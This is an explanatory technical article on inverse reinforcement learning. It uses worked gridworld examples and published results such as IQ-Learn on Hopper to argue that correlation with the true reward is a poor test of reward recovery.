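# Why correlation with the true reward is a poor test of inverse reinforcement learning

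## Inverse reinforcement learning and the correlation test

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. The agent, called the expert, may be a driver, a helicopter pilot or another program. The methods represent its goals as a reward function, which assigns a number to each step the expert takes. To test a method, researchers often run it on an expert whose reward function they already know, then compute the Pearson correlation between that function (the true reward) and the one the method produced (the learned reward). They treat a coefficient near 1 as a sign that the method has recovered the true reward. How reliable that sign is depends on the link between rewards and behaviour, which ordinary reinforcement learning describes mathematically.

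### Rewards, policies and returns

The standard model of an agent that acts step by step is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, the probability of each next state s′ given the current state s and action a, a reward function R(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

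For example, a robot might move along a corridor of three cells, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right. The cells are its states, and its actions are left and right. Moving into an end wall leaves it where it is. It starts in cell 1. The robot gets a reward of 0 for a step that ends in cell 1, 0.5 for cell 2, and 1 for cell 3.

A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state, and its *return* is the discounted sum of its rewards:

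$$G = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^{t}\, R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a robot that always moves right collects 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, for a total of 9.5, and one that always moves left collects nothing. An *optimal policy* is one with the highest expected return. In the corridor, that means moving right in every cell. Reinforcement learning searches for such a policy given a reward function.

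### From behaviour back to reward

Writing down the reward function is often the hard part. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as an example. A driver trades off following distance, speed, choice of lane and much else. Abbeel and Ng said they could drive competently but could not confidently state how much weight each factor should get.

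Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward from the driving. Its input is the decision process without the reward function, plus demonstrations, which are recorded episodes of the expert's states and actions. Some methods also need the transition probabilities, while others use recorded transitions. The output is a learned reward under which the expert's behaviour is optimal or close to it. As the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes, most methods alternate between adjusting the reward so that the expert scores better than the current policy and improving the policy on the adjusted reward. The resulting policy is the jointly trained policy. It learned from a reward that kept changing, so it is not the same as a policy trained from scratch on the finished reward.

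However, behaviour does not determine the reward. If a method outputs a reward of zero for every step in the corridor, every policy has a return of 0, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. The zero reward fits the demonstrations perfectly but contains no information about them. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Ng and Russell with first noticing the problem. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. They addressed it by choosing, from the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from the alternatives.

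More demonstrations of the same kind do not identify the true reward. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, point out that infinitely many rewards explain the demonstrations however many there are. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that this ambiguity remains even when the optimal behaviour is known perfectly. Narrowing the set of possible rewards requires different data, such as demonstrations under the same reward in sufficiently different environments.

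Nor are the surviving candidates all as empty as the zero reward. The corridor has plenty of others, one of which swaps the payments for cells 1 and 2:

| Step ends in | True reward | Zero reward | Swapped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cell 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Cell 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Under the swapped reward, moving right is still the only optimal policy. Its return from cell 1 is 9, compared with 5 for staying put. Potential shaping produces more rewards with the same optimal policies by adding a term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the original reward.

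A method has to break these ties somehow, so its output depends on its tie-breaking rule as well as on the expert. For example, *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a weighted average of the reward over actions is known in every state. The paper sensibly puts the true rewards into the same normal form before making any comparison, since otherwise part of any mismatch would come from the tie-breaking rule.

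### The Pearson coefficient and its choices

Given n samples, let xᵢ be the true reward of sample i and yᵢ its learned reward, with means x̄ and ȳ. The Pearson correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

The coefficient equals 1 when the points (xᵢ, yᵢ) lie on a rising straight line and −1 when they lie on a falling one. For a constant reward, such as the zero reward, the denominator is 0, so the coefficient is undefined. Many papers also report Spearman's rank correlation, which applies the same formula to the ranks of the values.

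Researchers have used correlation to evaluate inverse reinforcement learning since at least 2017, and still do. *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bellman Gradient Iteration* (2017) tracked a correlation coefficient on a 10 × 10 gridworld as observations came in. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) used Pearson and Spearman coefficients to test whether the algorithm could recover the ground-truth rewards. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports average correlations of 0.77 (Pearson) and 0.85 (Spearman) for its method over six maze and manipulation tasks.

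The formula doesn't specify what counts as a sample, so a researcher has to choose. A sample can be a single step or a whole episode, in which case x and y are totals over the episode. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) used episodes for its coefficient of 0.99 on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The choice can even change the sign of the correlation. Suppose a successful episode of three steps has true rewards 0, 0, 1 and learned rewards 1, 0, 0, and a failed episode of three steps has zeros throughout under both. The correlation is 1 when computed over the two episode totals, but −0.2 when computed over the six steps.

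The researcher also has to choose the coverage distribution, which is the distribution of steps or episodes that the samples come from. The corridor has six possible steps, two for each cell. Over all six, the swapped reward correlates with the true one at 0.5. But the expert walks from cell 1 to cell 3 and stays there, so its steps end only in cell 2 or cell 3, and a sample of them leaves out the disagreement about cell 1. Over those steps the coefficient is exactly 1, because two distinct points always lie on a straight line.

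Published tests differ widely in the states they use to compare rewards. *Reward-free World Models for Online Imitation Learning* (2024) used five trajectories generated by the trained model. Tran and colleagues ran a more informative test, reporting the correlation coefficient separately for states that a task's demonstrations visit and for states that only other tasks visit. On the unvisited states in a simulated recommender system with 128 tasks, their method reached 0.78, while a baseline that fits each task on its own reached 0.18. They report that single-task estimates sometimes got the direction of the reward backwards outside the visited states. The correlation also depends on when in training it is measured. In the multi-agent experiments of 2019, the rewards from a rival method called MA-GAIL correlated highly with the true reward early on, but much less as training continued.

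Still, there are good reasons to use the coefficient. Once the samples exist, the test only requires evaluating two functions on them. Training a new policy on the learned reward often takes a lot of computation, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) note in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, and can fail because of the training algorithm even when the reward is fine. The coefficient is also unaffected by changes of scale and offset. If the learned reward is λR + c, with λ positive and R the true reward, the correlation is 1 whatever λ and c are. Chen and colleagues give this as a merit of the test, and in the basic theory it is one. When a discounted task never ends, replacing R by λR + c turns every return G into λG + c/(1 − γ), which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

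Correlation ignores a reward's offset and scale, but both can affect behaviour. The offset matters if the agent can end the episode. Suppose each ordinary step in a maze has a reward of −1 and the step through the exit, which ends the episode, has a reward of 0. The best policy is then to leave by the shortest route. If we add 2 to every reward, the correlation between the old and new rewards is exactly 1. But with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, wandering forever now has a return of 10 and stepping through the exit has a return of 2, so an optimal agent never leaves. Scale matters if the expert is not strictly optimal. Many current methods assume an expert that picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/ε), where Q is the action's long-run value and ε is a fixed temperature. With ε = 1 and a single choice between rewards of 1 and 0, such an expert takes the better action 73%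 of the time. Multiplying the rewards by 10 raises this to over 99.99% without changing the correlation.

### Three meanings of "recovered"

Papers speak of reward recovery in at least three senses, and a method can succeed in one and fail in another.

*Identifying the true reward* means learning the expert's reward function, apart from any differences the researcher has agreed to ignore. The correlation test checks for this directly, ignoring differences in scale and offset. The swapped reward in the corridor fails the test because no change of scale and offset turns one column of the table into the other.

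*Reproducing the expert's behaviour* in the training environment is a weaker requirement than recovering the true reward, and the swapped reward is enough for it. Abbeel and Ng's method relies on this difference. They assumed that the true reward has the form w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists features of the state (a collision, say, or being in the middle lane) and w holds the unknown weights. The expected return of a policy π is then w·μ(π), where μ(π) is the expected discounted sum of the features. If a policy's feature sums lie within ε of the expert's, its return lies within ε of the expert's for every weight vector of length at most 1, including the true one. Their algorithm is therefore guaranteed to perform nearly as well as the expert on the true reward, even though it may never recover that reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction, with one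 measure for the distance between the expert's trajectories and the imitator's and another for the error in the reward's parameters.

Many people want a reward so that they can *produce good behaviour in a changed environment*. Copying the expert's actions would be enough if the environment stayed the same. If cell 3 of the corridor is closed, the robot should stop in cell 2 under the true reward, for a return of 5. A robot that is optimal for the swapped reward stays in cell 1 and earns a true return of 0. Gleave and colleagues give the example of an agent that should prefer A to B to C but learns to prefer A to C to B. It behaves perfectly until A becomes unreachable, and then it chooses C, the worst option. Tran and colleagues measured the effect in their recommender system by withholding each user's favourite genre. Without this change, copying actions and IQ-Learn were both competitive.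 As the change pushed users into states their demonstrations had not covered, IQ-Learn lost about 17 percentage points of normalised return for each 10-point increase in the percentage of time spent in those states, while the return of the researchers' own method stayed roughly flat.

### The two claims

Arora and Doshi made an early version of the case against comparing rewards directly, though they discussed the numerical distance between two reward functions rather than correlation. They argued that this distance can be large when behaviour is the same, because rescaling a reward does not change the optimal policy, and small when behaviour differs, because two rewards that agree almost everywhere may differ at a few decisive steps. Pearson correlation solves the rescaling problem, but it can still be high when rewards differ at decisive steps, and low when equivalent rewards differ by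 more than scale and offset.

Let R be the true reward, R̂ the learned reward, and ρ_D(R, R̂) their Pearson correlation over a coverage distribution D. Let *regret* be the true return lost by following an optimal policy for R̂ instead of one for R. If R̂ has several optimal policies, we use the one with the highest regret. The environment is the training environment unless stated otherwise.

- **Not necessary:** there are environments, rewards and coverage distributions for which ρ_D(R, R̂) is far below 1 and the regret is zero.
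- **Not sufficient:** for any threshold below 1, however close, there are environments, rewards and coverage distributions for which ρ_D(R, R̂) exceeds the threshold and the regret is large.

The corridor is a mild example of the first claim, because the correlation coefficient over all six steps is 0.5 and the regret is zero. The maze with the shifted reward illustrates the second claim.

Both claims are about what can happen, so one example is enough to establish each, and neither implies that correlation misleads in most experiments. The second claim does not hold when a discounted task never ends and the coefficient is exactly 1 over a distribution that includes every possible step. In that case R̂ = λR + c with λ positive, so the regret is zero. In such tasks, a bad policy can accompany a high correlation only if the samples missed some steps or the coefficient was below 1. A shortfall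 of 0.01 can be enough if the errors occur at the steps that determine what the agent does.

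## IQ-Learn on Hopper: what a correlation of 0.99 measured

The best-known correlation with the true reward in this literature is the 0.99 that *IQ-Learn* reports for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. IQ-Learn is mainly a method for imitating an expert. It trains a Q-function and derives both a policy and a reward from it, rather than training a reward function directly. Garg and colleagues used the correlation to check that the derived reward was meaningful.

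### Reading a reward off a Q-function

A Q-function Q(s, a) gives the long-run value of taking action a in state s and carrying on from there. IQ-Learn uses the "soft" version, in which the agent also earns a bonus for randomness in its choices. With a finite set of actions, the Q-function then determines a value for each state and a policy:

$$V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a), \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)$$

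Actions with higher Q-values are more likely, but none has a probability of zero. The Q-values also satisfy a consistency condition, the soft Bellman equation: the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward and solves this equation for Q. IQ-Learn starts from Q and rearranges the equation to get the reward:

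$$r(s,a,s') = Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$$

Suppose training in the three-cell corridor with γ = 0.9 has produced Q-values of 2 for right and 1 for left in cell 1, and 3 for right and 1 for left in cell 2. The state values are 2.313 for cell 1 and 3.127 for cell 2. Moving right from cell 1 has a decoded reward of 2 − 0.9 × 3.127 = −0.81. Moving left from cell 1, into the wall, has a decoded reward of 1 − 0.9 × 2.313 = −1.08.

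These Q-values are invented, but the result holds for any others. Any set of Q-values determines both a policy and a reward, and the policy is optimal, in the soft sense, for that reward. IQ-Learn's policy can therefore imitate the expert very well even if the decoded reward doesn't resemble the true one, which is a good reason to test the reward separately.

Training selects the Q-function by maximising

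$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\phi\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')\big)\big] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[V(s_0)\big], \qquad \phi(x) = x - \frac{x^2}{4\alpha}$$

The expression inside φ is the decoded reward, so the first term raises the reward of steps in the demonstrations, while the squared part of φ stops that reward from growing without limit. The second term subtracts what the learner's policy would earn under the decoded reward, including the randomness bonus. The method therefore favors a reward under which the expert does well and the learner does badly. Because Hopper's actions are continuous, the sum in V(s) is impractical to compute, so IQ-Learn trains a second network as the policy and alternates between updating it and updating Q.

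Garg and colleagues also derive a condition that the reward satisfies at the optimum. For the φ above, it works out as

$$r(s,a) = 2\alpha\left(1 - \frac{\rho(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a)}\right)$$

where ρ and ρ_E are the discounted frequencies with which the learner and the expert take that step. Steps that the expert takes more often than the learner get a positive reward, and steps that it takes less often get a negative one. If the learner copied the expert perfectly, the reward would be zero at every step the expert takes. The randomness bonus keeps the learner from doing so, and some signal remains.

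The true reward does not appear in this formula. Any correlation with it must come from the expert's tendency to take steps with high reward. The strength of that correlation has to be measured.

### The Hopper result

Garg and colleagues trained IQ-Learn on 10 expert demonstrations of Hopper and compared the recovered rewards with the simulator's. They did the same for two other imitation methods, GAIL and SQIL. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) trains a classifier to tell the expert's steps from the learner's, and rewards the learner for steps it classifies as the expert's. SQIL (soft Q imitation learning) gives a fixed reward of 1 to steps from the demonstrations and 0 to the learner's own. The Pearson correlation with the simulator's rewards was 0.99 for IQ-Learn, 0.90 for GAIL and 0.72 for SQIL.

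The IQ-Learn paper concluded that its recovered rewards were "almost linear with the actual rewards" and that the method could therefore be used for inverse reinforcement learning. As further evidence, it reported that on a small gridworld IQ-Learn recovered rewards very similar to those of an established method, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and did so more than three times as fast. It also acknowledged that the recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics and so do not transfer easily to a different environment.

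The paper's main text quotes only the Hopper figure, but an appendix gives coefficients for five tasks:

| Task | Pearson correlation | What the true reward pays for |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.99 | Each step that a pole stays balanced |
| Hopper | 0.99 | Each step upright, plus forward speed |
| LunarLander | 0.92 | Approaching the pad and landing safely |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.86 | Forward speed |
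| Pong | 0.67 | Points won minus points lost |

Pong has the lowest coefficient, although IQ-Learn played it nearly as well as the expert, with an average score of 19 against 21. Good imitation evidently doesn't require a high correlation. Half-Cheetah is similar, since the policy trained on 10 demonstrations slightly outscored the expert.

### Which episodes?

The 0.99 correlation was calculated from totals for whole episodes, but Garg and colleagues do not specify whose episodes these were or how long they lasted. The 10 demonstrations may have been used only for training, or also as test episodes.

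In CartPole, the true reward is 1 at every step until the pole falls. Because it never varies from step to step, a correlation computed over steps would be undefined, so the 0.99 must come from episode totals. The true total for an episode is its length, which means that on this task the test measured how closely the learned total followed the number of steps.

Hopper episodes can also vary in length, because an episode ends when the robot falls, or after 1,000 steps if it doesn't. It is unclear whether the lengths varied in this test, and the meaning of the 0.99 depends heavily on whether they did.

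Suppose the episodes came from the expert. The expert's average return was 3,533, with a spread of 39, or about 1%. A robot that earns 3.5 per step and falls 100 steps early loses about 350, so early falls must have been rare and nearly all the episodes must have lasted close to 1,000 steps. A correlation of 0.99 would then be impressive, because the learned reward would track differences of around 1% between good episodes. The only caveat would be that the method might have trained on those same episodes.

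A high correlation would be far easier to get if the episodes came from policies of very different quality, such as those saved at different stages of training. Returns would then range from near zero to above 3,500, and much of the difference would come from how long the robot stayed up. A random policy has an average return of 14 on Hopper, mainly because it falls almost at once.

To see how easy, consider three invented episodes in which the robot earns 3 per step and stays up for different lengths of time. Let the learned reward be 1 at every step, whatever the robot does:

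| Episode length | True return | Return under a constant reward of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 300 | 100 |
| 500 steps | 1,500 | 500 |
| 1,000 steps | 3,000 | 1,000 |

The correlation between the two returns is exactly 1. It would still be above 0.999 if the true returns were slightly uneven, say 290, 1,520 and 3,010. But the constant reward contains no information about hopping. An agent trained on it only has to avoid falling, so standing still for 1,000 steps earns as much reward as any other behavior. Hopper gives a true reward of about 1 per step for staying upright, so standing still has a true return of about 1,000, compared with about 3,500 for the expert.

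The three episodes hide this because none of them shows a robot that stays up without moving. If we add such an episode, with a true return and a constant-reward return of 1,000 each, the correlation drops from 1 to 0.67. Comparing only episodes of equal length would also reveal the problem, because the constant reward would give them all the same total and the correlation would be undefined.

The example shows that a coefficient of 0.99 over episode totals cannot rule out a nearly constant reward unless we know which episodes went into it. It does not show that IQ-Learn's reward on Hopper was nearly constant. The five-task table is weak evidence that episode length contributed to the correlation. The two tasks with a coefficient of 0.99 are the only two that reward each step survived, while in Half-Cheetah, where every episode runs to the time limit, the coefficient was 0.86. But five tasks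 are too few to be sure, and they differ in many other ways.

GAIL's 0.90 is hard to interpret for the same reason. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that with unlimited data and computing power, GAIL's classifier ends up giving every step a 50% chance of coming from the expert, so it no longer distinguishes good steps from bad ones. A common form of the GAIL reward, −log(1 − D), where D is the classifier's output, is then about 0.69 for every step. Over episodes like the three in the table, such a reward would have a correlation of 1. Real classifiers don't reach this limit, so it may not explain the 0.90, but a GAIL reward could in principle have a high correlation on Hopper even if it is the same for every step.

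### Before and after IQ-Learn

Correlation had been in use for some years by then, though not always over the same kind of sample. In 2017, *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bellman Gradient Iteration* compared whole reward tables, which largely avoids the question of which states the sample covers. Its gridworld represents a car park, with a true reward of 1 at the exit and 0 in the other 99 cells. The algorithm processed 150,000 state-action pairs one at a time while keeping 30 candidate rewards. The paper calls the correlation between the most likely candidate and the true table the accuracy of the learned reward.

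The same paper also tested a learned reward in a simulated home, where a cleaning robot watched where a person walked and inferred which areas would need the most cleaning. With a neural network as the reward function, the robot used less energy to clean the whole floor than one that swept every area equally. This test is closer to how someone would use the reward in practice, but its result also depends on the cleaning task.

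*Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* made correlation a design goal in 2019. It extends AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning), which Fu, Luo and Levine had tested by training new policies on its learned rewards. The multi-agent version, MA-AIRL, separates the reward from a potential shaping term, partly to raise the learned reward's linear correlation with the true reward. In a competitive game where one agent tries to reach a target and another tries to stop it, MA-AIRL's average correlation was 0.69 (Pearson) and 0.72 (Spearman), compared with 0.45 and 0.54 for MA-GAIL, the multi-agent version of GAIL.

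The demonstrations in these experiments all lasted 50 steps, so differences in length could not have raised a constant reward's correlation with the true reward. This may partly explain why MA-GAIL's correlation collapsed during training while GAIL's was high on Hopper, although the two papers differ in too many ways to compare directly.

The paper's cooperative results are a bigger problem for the correlation test. In one task, a speaker guides a listener to a landmark. MA-GAIL's policies averaged a return of −12.81, almost the same as the experts' −12.71 and far better than the −125.83 of random play. Yet its learned reward had a Pearson correlation of only 0.61, though the Spearman coefficient was higher, at 0.88. The policies were trained jointly with the reward, so their success does not show that the final reward would train good policies from scratch. But anyone who judged MA-GAIL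 by its Pearson coefficient would have badly underestimated how well it imitated the experts.

*Reward-free World Models for Online Imitation Learning* applied the correlation test to a descendant of IQ-Learn in 2024. Its method, IQ-MPC, learns a model of the environment and uses it to plan ahead, decoding rewards from Q-values with IQ-Learn's formula. The paper compares IQ-MPC with IQ-Learn on four tasks from a different set of simulations. IQ-MPC had the higher Pearson correlation on all four:

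| Task | IQ-Learn | IQ-MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper Hop | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Walker Run | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Cheetah Run | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Quadruped Run | 0.88 | 0.93 |

IQ-Learn's correlation with the true reward was 0.99 on one hopping robot but only 0.49 on another in later experiments. The demonstrations in the later experiments all had 500 steps, so differences in length could not raise the correlation. The drop can't all be attributed to this, because the simulator and the true reward also differed. Still, the two figures show that a correlation from a single task is weak evidence about a method in general.

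In the IQ-MPC paper, the decoded rewards were more scattered where the true reward was high. The paper suggests that this is because several equivalent rewards lead to the same optimal behaviour, but still takes the positive correlation as evidence that its model can handle inverse reinforcement learning.

Papers in 2026 still report correlation with the true reward, often with more care about what it covers. For example, Tran and colleagues evaluated reward recovery separately on states that appear in a task's demonstrations and states that don't, and also measured regret in changed environments.

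*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) studies human participants, whose true rewards nobody knows. It correlates the rewards that two versions of AIRL learned from the same person. The two versions agreed about as closely as repeated runs of one version, which correlated at roughly 0.80 to 0.85 in a pedestrian task. This is useful evidence that the results are stable, but two closely related methods can easily share the same mistake.

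*IR$^3$* (2026) reconstructs the reward that shaped a language model. It reports both coefficients and how much the top 10% of responses under each reward overlap, because overall correlations "can miss critical disagreements" among the highest-scoring responses.

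## Different rewards for the same task: the gridworld and PointMass examples

In the speaker-and-listener task, MA-GAIL imitated the experts almost perfectly, but the reward it learned had a Pearson correlation of only 0.61 with the true one. A correlation this low does not show that the learned reward is wrong, because two reward functions can assign different values to most steps and still make the same behaviour optimal, even after the environment changes. Potential shaping is the standard way to construct such a pair.

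### Potential shaping

Take any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. Potential shaping replaces the reward R with

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

On each step, the agent's reward includes an added term, the discounted potential of the state it enters minus the potential of the state it leaves. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied terms like this as hints that a designer adds to speed up training. But an agent that gets a bonus for each step towards a goal, with no penalty for stepping back, may collect more reward by going back and forth than by reaching the goal. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" of this sort to bonuses that were not potential-based.

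Potential-based bonuses are safe because they cancel. Over the first three steps of an episode, the discounted shaping terms are

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big) + \big(\gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \gamma^2\Phi(s_2)\big) = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. After T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. If the task never ends, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first of these terms shrinks to zero, so the shaped return is

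$$G' = G - \Phi(s_0)$$

Policies can't influence where the episode starts, so from any given starting state, shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount. The ranking of policies, and therefore the set of optimal policies, stays the same. The proof doesn't use the transition probabilities, so it holds in every environment with the same states, actions and discount factor.

If episodes can end, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains unless the designer sets the potential of every terminal state to zero. This explains what went wrong in the maze where we added 2 to every reward. With γ = 0.9, a potential of −20 in every ordinary state adds exactly 2 to every ordinary step. But the step through the exit leads to a terminal state with potential 0, so proper shaping would add 20 to that step, and we added only 2. With proper shaping, the agent would earn 20 for leaving and 10 for wandering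 forever, so it would leave.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse. If a designer adds a term that cannot be written as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), there is some environment and some original reward for which the addition makes the agent behave suboptimally. The course notes *Reward Shaping* point out that this proof relies on an assumption about the transition probabilities, and that later work weakened this assumption. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), for instance, shows that potential shaping is still the only safe addition when the designer knows certain things about those probabilities.

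The converse is about all environments at once, and in one fixed environment many other changes to the reward are harmless. The swapped reward in the corridor is not a shaped version of the true one, so closing cell 3 exposed the difference. Gleave and colleagues give a similar pair of rewards on a 3 × 3 grid, called Path and Cliff. When moves always succeed, both rewards have the same optimal policy. When the agent can slip, the best policy for Cliff switches from the middle row to the top row, which incurs a penalty of 1 but avoids the risk of a fall with a penalty of 4.

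### A correlation of exactly zero

An environment has two states, X and Y. At each step the agent may stay or move, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. Reward A is 1 for every step that ends in Y, including staying there. Reward B is A shaped with Φ(X) = 0 and Φ(Y) = −2. Under B, the reward for moving from X to Y is 1 + 0.5 × (−2) − 0 = 0, and the reward for staying in Y is 1 + 0.5 × (−2) + 2 = 2. Reward C is A shaped with Φ(Y) = −4 instead.

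| Step | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X to X | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X to Y | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Y to X | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Y to Y | 1 | 2 | 3 |

B gives a reward of 2 for every step that starts in Y. It rewards the same thing as A, but one step later, and at a discount factor of 0.5 a reward of 2 on the next step is worth 1 now.

Over the four possible steps, the correlation between A and B is exactly 0, because B depends only on where a step starts, A only on where it ends, and the four steps include each combination of start and end once. The correlation between A and C is −0.24. Rank correlation with A is no better, at 0 for B and −0.45 for C.

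Yet the best policy under all three rewards is to go to Y and stay there. From X, this has a return of 2 under each of them, compared with 0 for staying in X. From Y, staying forever has returns of 2, 4 and 6 under A, B and C, and leaving for good has returns of 0, 2 and 4, so staying is better by 2 under each reward. C gives a larger immediate reward for leaving Y (4) than for staying (3), but an agent that leaves gives up all the later rewards for staying.

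So if A is the true reward and a method outputs B or C, the regret is zero and the correlation is zero or negative. This is a stronger case than the corridor, where the swapped reward had a correlation of 0.5 and stopped working when a cell closed. Here, as Φ(Y) becomes more negative, the correlation falls toward −0.45 but never reaches it.

### Sparse and Dense

Gleave and colleagues illustrate the same effect with two more rewards on their 3 × 3 grid, Sparse and Dense. Dense is a rescaled and shaped version of Sparse, so both have the same optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities, even though their heatmaps look like rewards for different tasks. For the gridworld, Gleave and colleagues report distances that allow for shaping, such as their own measure EPIC, but no raw correlations.

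The paper does report a correlation for PointMass, a simulation in which an agent accelerates left or right along a line and tries to reach the origin. The sparse reward is 1 when the agent is within 0.05 of the origin and 0 elsewhere. The dense reward adds a shaping term based on the distance |x| from the origin. The paper gives it as Sparse(x) + |x′| − |x|, which omits the discount factor of 0.99 that exact shaping would put in front of |x′|. The sign is also surprising, because |x′| − |x| is positive when the agent moves away from the origin. This makes no difference to the theory, since shaping with either Φ or −Φ leaves the optimal policies unchanged. But a person reading the dense reward step by step could easily conclude that the task was to move away from the origin.

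The test sampled 131,072 episodes from a policy that acted at random and compared the returns under the two rewards. Gleave and colleagues report the result as a Pearson distance, defined as

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

which is 0 for a correlation of 1 and 1 for a correlation of −1. For an equivalent sparse and dense pair, the distance was 0.56. Rearranging gives ρ = 1 − 2D², or a correlation of about 0.37. Sampling error can't explain this, since the 95% confidence intervals for these episode-return distances were at most 0.016 wide.

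This happens even though agents maximise returns and shaping preserves the ranking of policies, because PointMass episodes start in random states. Shaping subtracts Φ(s₀) from the return. This would not affect the correlation if every episode started in the same state, but with random starts it adds variation unrelated to how well the agent acts. The agent in this test acted at random, so it probably spent little time within 0.05 of the origin. Its sparse returns would then have varied little, and the starting position could easily have had the largest effect on the correlation.

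The two-state example shows how this works with four endless episodes. From each starting state, one episode ends up permanently in Y and another in X.

| Episode | Return under A | Return under C |
|---|---|---|
| Start in X, stay in X | 0 | 0 |
| Start in X, go to Y | 2 | 2 |
| Start in Y, go to X | 0 | 4 |
| Start in Y, stay in Y | 2 | 6 |

The correlation is 1 for the two episodes that start in X and 1 for the two that start in Y, but 0.45 for all four together.

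Random starts can also raise the correlation. Gleave and colleagues point out that shaping can give the episode-return distance arbitrary values when there are two or more starting states. Suppose we compare A with its opposite, −A, which penalises the agent for every step that ends in Y. If we shape both with Φ(Y) = −100, their returns over the same four episodes have a correlation of 0.999, even though the agent should still go to Y under A and to X under −A. The correlation is high because nearly all the variation in returns comes from the starting state.

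In language models, where each prompt is a starting state, the equivalent of Φ(s₀) is a separate offset for each prompt.

How much this matters depends on the rewards. In Half-Cheetah and Hopper, Gleave and colleagues compared hand-written rewards that all had similar shaping, and the correlation of episode returns gave reasonable results. On Hopper it even showed whether two rewards were for movement in the same direction, which EPIC did not. They still advise against using it alone. The test is riskier for a learned reward than for a hand-written one, because the person running it doesn't know how much shaping the learned reward contains.

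### What demonstrations can identify

One might answer that a good method should find the true reward itself, and that B is a failure if the expert was trained on A. But the demonstrations may contain nothing that separates A from B. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what is left undetermined when the expert is entropy-regularised, meaning that it earns the same kind of randomness bonus as IQ-Learn's agent. Suppose we know its policy π̄ exactly, along with the transition probabilities T and the weight λ of the bonus. Then we can pick any function v of the state, and the reward

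$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \bar\pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

makes π̄ the optimal policy and v its value function. No other rewards fit. The difference between any two that do is a shaping term, averaged over the possible next states.

Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state.

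With λ = 1, an expert in the two-state environment goes to Y (or stays there) 73% of the time under each of the rewards A, B and C. No number of demonstrations could therefore distinguish the three rewards, but a method still has to choose some v. Cao and colleagues note that many methods implicitly treat the expert as myopic, which amounts to making v constant. With v = 0, the formula gives −0.31 for steps that end in Y and −1.31 for steps that end in X. These values equal reward A minus 1.31.

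This output has a correlation of 1 with the true reward if the experimenter trained the expert on A, 0 if on B, and −0.24 if on C. The data, the method and its output are the same in all three cases, so the score depends only on which of the three equivalent rewards the experimenter used.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the analysis to rewards that also depend on the next state. Such rewards can be redistributed among the possible next states without changing any policy's expected return, provided the average stays the same. For example, if pressing a button turns on a red or a green light with equal probability, a reward of 1 for either colour has the same average as 10 for red and −8 for green. They prove that two rewards rank all policies identically in a given environment exactly when the rewards differ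 by potential shaping, positive scaling and this kind of redistribution. They also prove that demonstrations from an entropy-regularised expert determine the reward up to shaping and redistribution, so the remaining ambiguity doesn't affect how policies rank in the environment where the expert acted.

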